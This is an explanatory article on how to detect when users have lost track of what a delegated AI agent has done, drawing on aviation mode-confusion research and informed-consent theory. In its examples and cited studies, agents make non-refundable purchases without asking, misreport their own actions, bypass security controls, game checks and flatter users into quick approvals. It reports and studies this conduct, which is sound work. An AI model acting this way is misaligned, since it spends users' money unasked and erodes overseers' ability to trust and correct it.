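# Detecting that a user no longer understands what an AI agent is doing for them

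## What it means to lose track of an agent's work

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little direction between steps. People use agents to write software, plan holidays, compare products and fill in forms. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegating a task as transferring the authority to carry it out. That authority always comes with some discretion. An agent asked to "fix this piece of code" decides how to do it and what to report back. The paper cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

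An agent may run for minutes or hours, and few users will watch the whole time. Two interface features help them keep up. The trace is a record, which users can open and read, of the agent's steps, tool calls (requests to outside programs) and stated reasons. An approval prompt is the agent's request for permission to take a single action, such as making a payment. Otherwise, users rely on a mental model, which is their working picture of what the agent does and how it will behave. A user who believes the agent always asks before spending money will take an hour of silence to mean that it has spent none. If that belief is wrong, the agent may have spent money without the user realizing it, much as a pilot in a quiet cockpit can be wrong about what the autopilot is doing.

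### A trip the agent has already paid for

A hypothetical user asks an agent to book a refundable trip for under £600 and leaves it to work. The refundable fare sells out in the meantime, so the agent buys a non-refundable one for £540. Later the user comes back and types "hold that until my boss agrees".

The message makes sense only if the agent has bought nothing. A person can hold a quote or a plan, but the agent has already spent the £540. The message therefore shows that the user has a false belief, even though it reads as an ordinary instruction, with no question or complaint to suggest confusion.

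They probably hold a second false belief too. They asked for a refundable fare, so they presumably expect that whatever the agent books will be refundable, though nothing in the message shows this. A reply of "I have already booked it, for £540" would correct the first belief but not the second. The price is under the limit, so the user would have no reason to be suspicious and might well relax, thinking that they can cancel if the boss refuses.

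### From situation awareness to the comprehension gap

This user lacks what human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as noticing the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. She treats these as three levels, with the higher ones depending on the lower.

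In the trip, the first level, perception, would be noticing the entry in the trace where the payment went through. The second, comprehension, would be seeing that £540 is at risk because the fare is non-refundable and the boss hasn't decided. The third, projection, would be anticipating what the agent will do next. If the task also includes a hotel, a user at this level expects the agent to pay for one next, on the same dates, and can stop it in time. People can manage one level and fail at the next. Endsley observed that a novice may perceive as much as an expert and still fall far short in understanding how it fits together.

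Critics have complained that the concept of situation awareness is circular. An investigator infers from a pilot's bad response that the pilot lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the response. One way to avoid this is to establish what the person believed separately from what they did wrong. The idea of a comprehension gap does this for delegated tasks. It is a difference between the real state of the task and the user's belief about it that would matter to the user's decisions. If the agent has bought a fare and the user believes it hasn't, an observer can record both facts before anything goes wrong.

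The condition about decisions keeps the idea from covering everything the user doesn't know or gets wrong. An agent that books a trip may visit a dozen websites, and the user will be ignorant or mistaken about most of what happened there. A rough test is to imagine telling the user the truth and asking whether they would now do anything differently. They wouldn't if they learned which website the agent tried first, but they would call the airline or find the boss if they learned about the fare. The answer depends on the user as well as on the task. Someone whose employer pays for cancelled travel could be just as wrong about the fare, but it wouldn't be worth interrupting them to correct it.

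### Lost, and wrong without knowing it

Some users know that they have lost track. They come back to a long trace, can't find their place in it and type "wait, where are we?" They have no clear belief about what the agent is doing, and they do most of the detecting themselves by asking, pausing the agent or scrolling back.

The user in the trip example thinks they know where things stand, so they give instructions, approve things and move on without asking questions. If the agent asked whether they understood what was happening, they would sincerely say yes. A confidently mistaken user is much harder to detect than a confused one because they show no signs of confusion. The system has to work out what the user believes and compare that with what has happened, often with very little evidence. "Hold that until my boss agrees" reveals the false belief because it presupposes something the record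 contradicts. If the user had typed "thanks, looks good" instead, the conversation would have contained no sign of that belief.

Neither condition is the same as distress or disagreement. A user may be furious because they know exactly what the agent bought, while the trip user is calm. A user who has read that the fare is non-refundable, and thinks the agent should have asked before buying it, understands what happened but objects to it. Explaining the purchase again would be useless and probably insulting, because they want the money back or a different agent.

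Some users also choose not to follow the details. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 20 employees of a large technology company booked holiday rentals or shopped online using what looked like an agent but was actually a researcher moving the mouse from another room. Participants generally said that in real life they would be unlikely to monitor such an agent in full, because watching it would use up the time it saved, though they recognised that they could then miss errors. But they consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as buying "something that's not cancellable", as one participant put it, and to tell them about any change to an agreed plan. These are stated wishes about imagined use, so they may not predict behaviour very well. Still, they suggest that the user in the trip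 example gave up following the details of the search by walking away, but probably didn't agree to a different kind of fare.

### Evidence from people using agents

People can lose track of an agent's work even while watching it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) gave 14 people half an hour to design an agent for a coffee chain's real website and try it out while logged in to an account with payment details. The agent's messages appeared in a chat panel beside the page it was working on. Participants paid close attention to both, but the researchers name seven who lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. One asked, "Did it already pick and it's waiting for the page to load?" This can lead to what aviation researchers call mode confusion, which is acting as if a machine were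 in one state when it is in another.

Seven participants also missed quick or subtle actions and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One did not notice the agent adding four croissants to the cart. Another reached the checkout expecting one item and found four. Five people had both problems, so nine of the 14 had at least one.

Those numbers should be read with care. Everyone in the study worked for the same technology company, and they were designing agents as well as using them, which divides attention. Some had switched off displays that would have helped. The participant who missed the croissants did so because they had not turned on the previews of the agent's actions. Liang and colleagues drew their counts from recordings and from what people said aloud, without a formal test of understanding, and they present their results as hypotheses for later work. It seems safe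 to say that attentive people can easily lose track during a short task, but the study does not establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) recruited 31 people who had never used an agent and gave each two 20-minute tasks, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides and budgeting a $2,000 stipend. Participants used either Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that shows a live view of its own computer. Fourteen participants encountered at least one operational error. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. Others saw that the agent had stalled and made up explanations, blaming an incompatible website, their own security settings or a badly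 worded request. They kept rewording their prompts until the interviewer stepped in.

Some of these people knew they were lost and some did not, and Shome and colleagues do not say how many of the 14 were in each group. OpenAI has since folded Operator into its ChatGPT Agent, so the silent freezing may no longer happen. Another misunderstanding seems more likely to persist. Operator repeatedly asked users to "take over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought this was a request to make the slides themselves, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

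None of this did much to lower people's opinion of the products. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 69 to 91 out of 100 across pairings of task and agent, and most counted as good or excellent. Shome and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain part of the high ratings. A satisfied user may still have a poor idea of what the agent did, and a satisfaction score doesn't measure that.

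Both studies give reasons to doubt that a fuller trace is enough to keep users from losing track of an agent's work. Manus produced its logs faster than anyone could read them, and the milestones users wanted were inside paragraphs of identically formatted text. One person saw the entries "scrolling down" and "clicking element" and could not tell whether they were jargon or a sign of a fault. That person had perceived the entries, which is Endsley's first level, but had not understood them, which is the second. In the coffee study, seven people struggled to follow the web page and the chat at the same time. Seven paused the agent to catch up, and one gave up on the chat.

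Reading the trace carefully can even create a false belief. One participant in the coffee study who looked at the trace had asked for a large latte. The agent's displayed reasoning recorded a large, but the agent put a medium in the cart. Another participant who looked at the trace mistook a raw description of the web page, which the agent receives as input, for the agent's reasoning, and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

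A study by Mittal and colleagues, published in October 2026, examines delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user does a task differently from how the user expected. A delegation failure concerns the agent's conduct, whereas a comprehension gap concerns the user's beliefs, and either can occur without the other. For example, a user who watches the agent buy the wrong fare has experienced a failure but has no gap, while a user who doesn't notice a correct purchase has only a gap. The trip involves both, and in the study's terms the agent's side of it would be an instruction violation together with "under-escalation", which means taking a consequential step without asking.

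The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted a list of failure types by hand from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, checking each suggestion themselves, until no new ones turned up. This gave 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier built on a language model then found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts across the whole collection. When compared with two human annotators on 95 posts, the classifier had 95% precision but missed about a third of the failures the humans found. Instruction violations made up 13.0% of the instances and under-escalation 4.2%. In another 10.3%, the agent misreported its own actions. A user who believes such a report has a comprehension gap more or less by definition.

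These percentages are shares of complaints, and people complain about what is striking or infuriating. To find out how common each failure is, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios of five failures and said whether they had met them. The two measures have almost nothing to do with each other (a rank correlation of 0.03), as the failures at either end of the survey, and one in between, illustrate:

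| Failure | Share of Reddit instances | Survey raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passes a check while missing its point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
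| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

With 14 to 17 raters for each failure, the survey figures are rough. A more serious problem is that nobody can report a failure they never noticed. The failures near the top of the table are visible in the agent's own replies, while a bypassed security control may leave nothing on the screen. Across the 23 categories, the failures rated easier to notice were also the ones more participants had experienced, and Mittal and colleagues suggest visibility as a reason. If they are right, the survey undercounts the failures that leave users confidently mistaken. Limited recall lowers the count further, since only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific delegation failure of their own before they saw any scenarios.

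Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they rated more serious tended to be the ones they rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and they judged both under-escalation and misreported actions to be serious and hard to notice. Many of these ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure, and they tended to rate it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had. Part of the pattern may therefore be fear of the unfamiliar. Still, "serious and hard to notice" seems about right for a non-refundable ticket bought in the user's absence.

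Complaints that agents failed to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% of the Reddit instances to 21% over the 18 months, while the share involving wasted time and resources or badly timed stopping rose. Mittal and colleagues think this may be because agents have become better at following instructions, and users have responded by giving them larger and more complex tasks. Those tasks leave users with more to keep track of.

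## How pilots lose track of automated aircraft

Airline pilots have handed long tasks to machines since the 1980s, when flight management systems became common. Pilots can program these computers to fly an aircraft from take-off to landing, so much of the job is supervision. Researchers have since worked out in some detail how a competent person can hold a false belief about a machine in front of them, and how to predict some of those beliefs from the machine's design.

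### Modes that change without a command

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to its user's actions. For example, the A key types a small letter or a capital depending on whether caps lock is on. Typing without realising that caps lock is on is a simple case of mode confusion, and researchers call the resulting unwanted capitals a mode error.

Early research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which change mode only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that cockpit automation no longer worked this way. A flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches an altitude the pilot programmed earlier, or when the current settings would make the aircraft unsafe. For example, if a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for too steep a climb, the system drops the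 requested climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe.

To keep track of an aircraft's mode, pilots have to remember their own actions, know which conditions trigger a mode change, and look at the right display when one is due. Someone using a word processor can avoid mode errors just by remembering what they last did. They also have to type something before anything goes wrong, whereas a pilot can make an error by doing nothing while the aircraft continues in a mode that nobody chose.

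In some cockpits, pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, and the active mode determines which one they are setting. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, lists this kind of mode error as a possible cause of the 1992 Airbus A320 crash at Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

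The mode change was less obvious in the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and any altitude limits already programmed no longer apply. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

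Sarter and Woods reason that the pilot can't have known how close he was to the earlier target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. This is plausible but circular, because they infer what he believed from the error that his belief is supposed to explain.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods used a simulated flight to find out what pilots believed before anything went wrong. From earlier surveys of pilots and observations of their training, they had a list of things pilots seemed to misunderstand. They worked with a flight instructor to write a scenario with tasks and events designed to reveal each misunderstanding. They also wrote probes, questions with known correct answers that test what a person believes about the task.

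Twenty airline pilots each flew the 60-minute scenario from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown this type of aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. The instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures. Most questions came during quiet stretches while the simulation kept running, unlike freeze probes, which stop it and hide the displays.

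Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. They had more trouble with unusual situations. Just before take-off, each pilot had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers and pushes them to take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back below that speed without disconnecting the autothrottle, it moves them forward again.

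Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had left it out. Two others weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand in case. The other four pilots gave the right answer immediately, but one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

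These answers show that the result of a probe depends heavily on its wording. The three pilots who corrected themselves had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, which people can recite but fail to use when a situation calls for it. Their answers to an open question revealed the problem, but a more pointed question reminded them of what they had missed. Conversely, the pilot who was following procedure would have passed any test that scored only the action.

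The researchers also asked the pilots which labels the cockpit display would show during take-off. The important ones are "N1", which means the autothrottle is driving the engines to take-off power, and "THR HOLD", which means the pilot can now move the levers by hand. Five pilots predicted both, 12 predicted one and three predicted neither. A pilot who doesn't expect a label is unlikely to notice if it doesn't appear.

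Later in the flight, after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't, so in a real conflict they might have tried a wrong one first.

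The observer then cut the signal for the glideslope, the beam that gives the correct angle of descent. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods observed this delay but did not time it. They conclude that removing something from a display may be a poor way to signal a fault. An agent's trace can have the same weakness. For example, a user may not notice that "refundable" appears beside the first fares the agent considers but not beside the one it buys.

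Experience made a large difference on only three of the tasks. However, five of the six newer pilots, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. Sarter and Woods compare this to giving a new target to a human colleague, who would understand that it is something to aim for. People presumably expect this understanding even more readily from an agent that converses in ordinary language.

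The pilots also seemed unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. They had more trouble in the simulator than earlier pilot surveys suggested, and one comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods, rarely encounter situations that would expose a mistaken belief, and get little useful feedback from the displays when they do. They offer this cautiously because they did not ask the pilots to rate their confidence in each answer.

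The study can't establish how often such errors occur on real flights, because the pilots were volunteers from one airline and the scenario deliberately concentrated on situations that are rare in service. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off without carrying it out. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who don't expect the levers to move would think to hold them. Still, the study shows that people with years of training can operate a machine competently every day while holding false beliefs about it, and that well-chosen questions can reveal those beliefs before an accident.

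### The altitude that the autopilot did not hold

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses one that Everett Palmer reported from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

Two autopilot settings were central to the incident. The first, the pitch mode, makes the aircraft climb at a chosen vertical speed, climb at whatever rate maintains a chosen airspeed, or hold its present altitude. The second, "altitude capture", can be armed separately and makes the aircraft stop climbing at a selected altitude. If the pilot doesn't arm it, an aircraft in either climbing mode keeps climbing.

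A fourth pitch mode links the two. When capture is armed and the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a levelling-off mode, which brings the aircraft smoothly to that altitude and holds it there. The autopilot also disarms capture when it enters this mode, which does no harm as long as the levelling-off mode stays on.

In the simulator, a crew flying level at 2,100 feet was cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the airspeed mode with capture still armed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed capture, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

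Before the levelling-off mode came on, turning the wheel would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. Because that mode was now on, turning the wheel cancelled the levelling off and put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with capture disarmed, so nothing would end the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that a controller might have assigned to another aircraft.

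The captain saw immediately that the aircraft was in the wrong place, but his explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, and the autopilot had later disarmed it. His only warning was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window on the display. Nobody could have read that and reacted in a tenth of a second, so telling pilots to pay more attention would not have prevented this error.

### Searching a design for surprises

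Rushby looks for such surprises before a pilot meets them. He writes two state machines, each describing a system as a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. One describes the real system, and the other describes a mental model that a pilot might plausibly have. He then defines what it means for the two to agree, and a computer checks every sequence of events for any that make them disagree.

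For the real autopilot, he records only which of the four pitch modes is on and whether capture is armed, leaving out speeds, climb rates and the actual altitude. Four rules cover the pilot selecting vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold mode, or pressing the capture button. Two more cover the aircraft nearing the selected altitude and reaching it.

The mental model is even simpler. This pilot believes that capture, once on, stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The model omits the levelling-off mode. A useful mental model leaves out whatever the operator can safely ignore, so the omission alone doesn't make this a bad one. The search tests whether the pilot can safely ignore the levelling-off mode.

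The condition for agreement is an invariant, a statement that should be true in every state the system can reach. With the variable names from Rushby's program, it reads:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

The left side is true if the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. The right side is true if capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off (`alt_cap`), since either will make it stop there. The invariant fails when the two sides differ, which happens if the pilot expects the aircraft to stop and it won't, or expects it to keep climbing and it won't.

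Rushby ran the search with a program called Murφ, pronounced "Murphy". It starts from an initial state, applies each rule, then applies each rule again to every new state it has reached, and continues until the invariant fails or no unexplored states remain. It found a failure in about a quarter of a second:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects capture? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
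| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot turns capture on | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is a simplified version of the captain's error. In the third row, the pilot's reason for expecting the aircraft to stop is already out of date, but the expectation stays correct until the pilot touches the controls.

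Nancy Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by examining a formal specification by hand, and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft begins to hold its altitude. When Rushby made the equivalent change in his model, Murφ found a new disagreement. If the pilot selected altitude hold on the way up, the autopilot would disarm capture while the pilot still expected it to be on. Rushby corrected that, and Murφ found another. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would think they had cancelled capture, but it would continue to level off. Once Rushby made the button do nothing during that phase, Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no errors.

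He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many disagreements. He then added a cockpit light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief could still be wrong between actions, but it was right after each one, when the pilot needs to predict what the aircraft will do. This suggests that a user may not need an accurate picture of what an agent is doing the whole time, if they can get one before giving an instruction.

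Rushby says he aims to find error-prone designs, not to explain human psychology. He doesn't need to know what any particular pilot thinks, because he can use a mental model that the training material would naturally suggest. If a reasonable simplification of the system misleads pilots, the designers should consider changing the system, its displays or its manual before blaming the pilot. He adds that if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

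Rushby says he doesn't know whether his rules match the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. A search that finds no errors shows that the design is free of them only for the mental models someone thought to test. The method also can't detect when a pilot has the right model but is too busy to use it.

### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who supervise automation are often worse at taking over when it fails than people who were doing the work themselves. It is more general than mode confusion, which concerns particular states of a machine. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, taking most of her examples from industrial plants.

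She argued that designers often automate a process because they regard its operators as unreliable, but still leave operators the jobs that the designers can't work out how to automate. One of those jobs is to take over when something unusual happens. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. An operator who used to be an expert may therefore be out of practice just when the process needs more skill than usual.

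An operator also needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge described this picture as predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, not just readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

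Operators can't realistically watch the automation continuously. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

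Bainbridge drew together earlier research and industrial experience but reported no experiment of her own. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept over the decisions, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

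The experiment gives better evidence than an accident report because it measured awareness separately from the speed of people's decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, as people went from working out answers to receiving them. The effect appeared within a single task, so years of fading skill can't explain it. Showing people more information may therefore do little if they never have to use it.

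### How far the comparison with agents holds

Much of this applies to agents. The trip example resembles the altitude incident. The refundable fare sold out without anyone commanding it, and after that the instruction to book a trip for under £600 could have a consequence the user didn't foresee.

Rushby's method fits this case fairly well. Suppose the user believes that they can still back out without losing money. That belief is correct if the agent has bought nothing, or if it has bought a refundable fare:

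`user_expects_free_exit = (nothing_bought or fare_refundable)`

Both sides are true when the user walks away, and they remain true after the refundable fare sells out, because the agent has not yet bought anything. The invariant fails when the agent pays £540 for the other fare. A stricter invariant that also covered what the agent is about to buy would have failed earlier, when the user could still have prevented the purchase.

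Unlike an autopilot, an agent has no documented list of modes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers build agents to handle different uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Searching every reachable state requires rules for what can happen next, which a language model doesn't come with.

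This rules out an exhaustive search of everything an agent might do, but Rushby did not model the whole aircraft either. Designers could list the few facts that matter most to a user's decisions, such as whether the agent has spent money, whether the user can get it back and whether the agent is waiting for an answer. The software around the language model can also have fixed rules. If a payment tool works only after the user approves the amount and refund terms, a designer can check that part exhaustively. For everything else, a system would have to compare the real state with what the user probably believes while the agent runs.

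Agent users also differ from pilots in their training. Airline pilots take courses on each type of aircraft, whereas the 31 people in Shome and colleagues' study had never used an agent. Sarter and Woods' percentages don't transfer to agent users, though, because users need to understand far less than pilots do and the pilots were asked unusually demanding questions. Their account of why false beliefs survive experience probably does transfer, since a user whose agent fails silently gets no more correction than a pilot who never has to abandon a take-off.

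An agent's user often has more time than a pilot to work out what has happened, because most agent tasks can wait and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Bainbridge's operators needed up to half an hour to build a picture of the process, and someone planning a trip can usually take that long. This advantage disappears once the agent does something irreversible, so it depends on the agent pausing beforehand. But a pilot stays in the cockpit, while the trip user went away and had to rebuild their picture from whatever the agent showed them when they came back.

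### Whether using agents wears down oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill people need to supervise them, which is a stronger claim than that users lose track of particular tasks. They summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer", and conclude that developers should treat the mental demands on users as seriously as an agent's capabilities.

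The position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites support parts of its claim to different degrees. In the most relevant study, experienced developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers took shortcuts in supervising the agents, but the study doesn't show that they had become less able to check the work properly if they tried.

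Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on AI use more generally, which links it to weaker critical thinking and a loss of professional skill. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They call this initial evidence. Writing an essay with a chatbot is different from supervising an agent, and the reduced connectivity may only mean that people were doing less of the work. Mitchell and colleagues also quote developers who find reviewing agents' output stultifying. This is good evidence that the developers are bored, but only weak evidence of lasting decline.

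A convincing test would follow the same agent users for months, measure how well they find errors in the agent's work, and compare them with similar people who did the tasks themselves. Bainbridge's argument about unused skills is a reason to expect some decline, especially in professionals who stop practising. Mitchell and colleagues present no evidence of how large the decline would be for agent users or how soon it would appear.

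The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve actions without much scrutiny, developers treat those approvals as signs of success when they train the next model, and the model learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage more quick approvals. Each step is believable, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people already prefer models that flatter them. But they call the loop "potential" and don't show it in any actual agent.

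They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with practice. The second is a prediction about how fast people learn.

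The evidence that people can lose track during a single task is much stronger, and the trip example assumes only that this can happen. The user in that example could be capable of judging a fare and still not know which one the agent bought. Asking the user what the agent bought would detect this, but not the decline that worries Mitchell and colleagues, because someone might know what the agent bought and no longer be able to tell whether it was a sensible choice.

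They suggest detecting that decline by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the user catches them. Bainbridge considered a related idea for keeping plant operators alert but rejected it, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. Planted errors in an agent's work might have the same effect if users couldn't tell them from real ones. The errors would also have to be harmless if missed, which is easy to arrange in a practice task but much harder in a real booking.

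## How much a user must understand for approval to count

No user knows everything an agent has done, so a system that looks for comprehension gaps needs a standard for which facts a user must understand before their approval counts as a real decision. People in medicine have debated a similar problem for decades, because patients agree to operations and drug trials that they only partly understand. That debate led to the theory of informed consent.

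### What makes consent valid

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the correct form. A patient who signs a form unread has met the hospital's rules without authorising very much. A well-informed 14-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation but still be too young to give legally valid consent.

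An approval prompt collects approval in the institutional sense. When a user clicks "Allow", the software records a permission and continues, whatever the user thought they were allowing.

Faden and Beauchamp required substantial but not complete understanding. People have to understand the facts that are material to their decision and know that they are authorising something. The definition of a comprehension gap sets a similar limit.

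Later accounts break consent into elements. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five: voluntariness, capacity, disclosure, understanding and decision. Disclosure and understanding matter most in the trip example. If the word "non-refundable" appears somewhere in the trace, the agent has arguably disclosed it, but the user may not know about it.

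Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, and Thomas Grisso, a psychologist, described four abilities in 1988 that doctors could use to judge whether a patient is capable of consenting. The trip user presumably has all four in general. The list is still useful because each ability is a place where a particular approval can go wrong:

| Ability | What a patient can do | What the trip user would do before payment |
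|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp what the doctor has told them about a treatment | Grasp that the fare costs £540 and that the airline won't refund it |
| Appreciation | See how this applies to their own illness | See that they will lose £540 if their boss refuses |
| Reasoning | Compare the options in light of what they want | Weigh this fare against a dearer refundable one, or against waiting |
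| Expressing a choice | Communicate a decision | Tell the agent to buy or to wait |

A click on an approval prompt is evidence only of the last.

### Knowing the words and misjudging one's own case

People can understand a fact without appreciating it. The best-known example is the therapeutic misconception, in which research participants confuse the research with ordinary treatment. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) traces the term to interviews with psychiatric patients that Appelbaum and colleagues reported in 1982.

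*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) describes those interviews. The participants could explain in theory how a trial assigns treatments by chance and why some people get a placebo, a dummy treatment. But when an interviewer asked one of them how they would get their own treatment, that person replied, "I hope it isn't by chance", and said that each participant would probably receive the medication they needed.

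Some patients in randomised trials still believe that their treatment will be chosen to suit them. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, an interview study from 2023, one patient correctly said that a computer would make a random selection, but then explained that staff would enter details of the patient's condition and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate. A member of staff recalled patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?"

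*Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people interpret what they hear about a trial through their existing belief that doctors choose treatments to suit the patient. Similarly, the trip user might read "non-refundable" on a payment screen, know what it means, and still assume they can get out of the booking, because they asked for a refundable trip and the agent is supposed to follow their instructions. Asking them what happens to the £540 if the boss says no would probably reveal this mistake, but asking what the word means would not.

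Christopher and colleagues tested whether a better explanation reduces patients' misconceptions about clinical trials. They asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial, and showed about half of them a 12-minute presentation on why trials assign treatments by chance, fix doses and conceal who gets which drug. On a scale of misconception from 10 to 50, the people who saw it averaged about 25 or 26 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 31 for the others. Roughly half of each group said they would join, so the explanation didn't obviously put people off, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The presentation may have worked because it covered the purpose of the procedure as well as the facts of the particular trial.

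A related error is to understand the nature of a trial but misjudge its odds, by expecting too much benefit or too little harm. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. The same mistake would matter less to most other patients. Some ethicists hold that confusing research with treatment always undermines consent, but that misjudging the odds matters more for some people than for others. Others think there is no sharp line between the two errors.

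In the trip example, almost any user could mistakenly believe that the fare was £530 without harm, but mistakenly believing that it was refundable means misunderstanding what kind of purchase it is. How much that misunderstanding matters depends on who would bear the cost, so a detector can't use one list of essential facts for every user.

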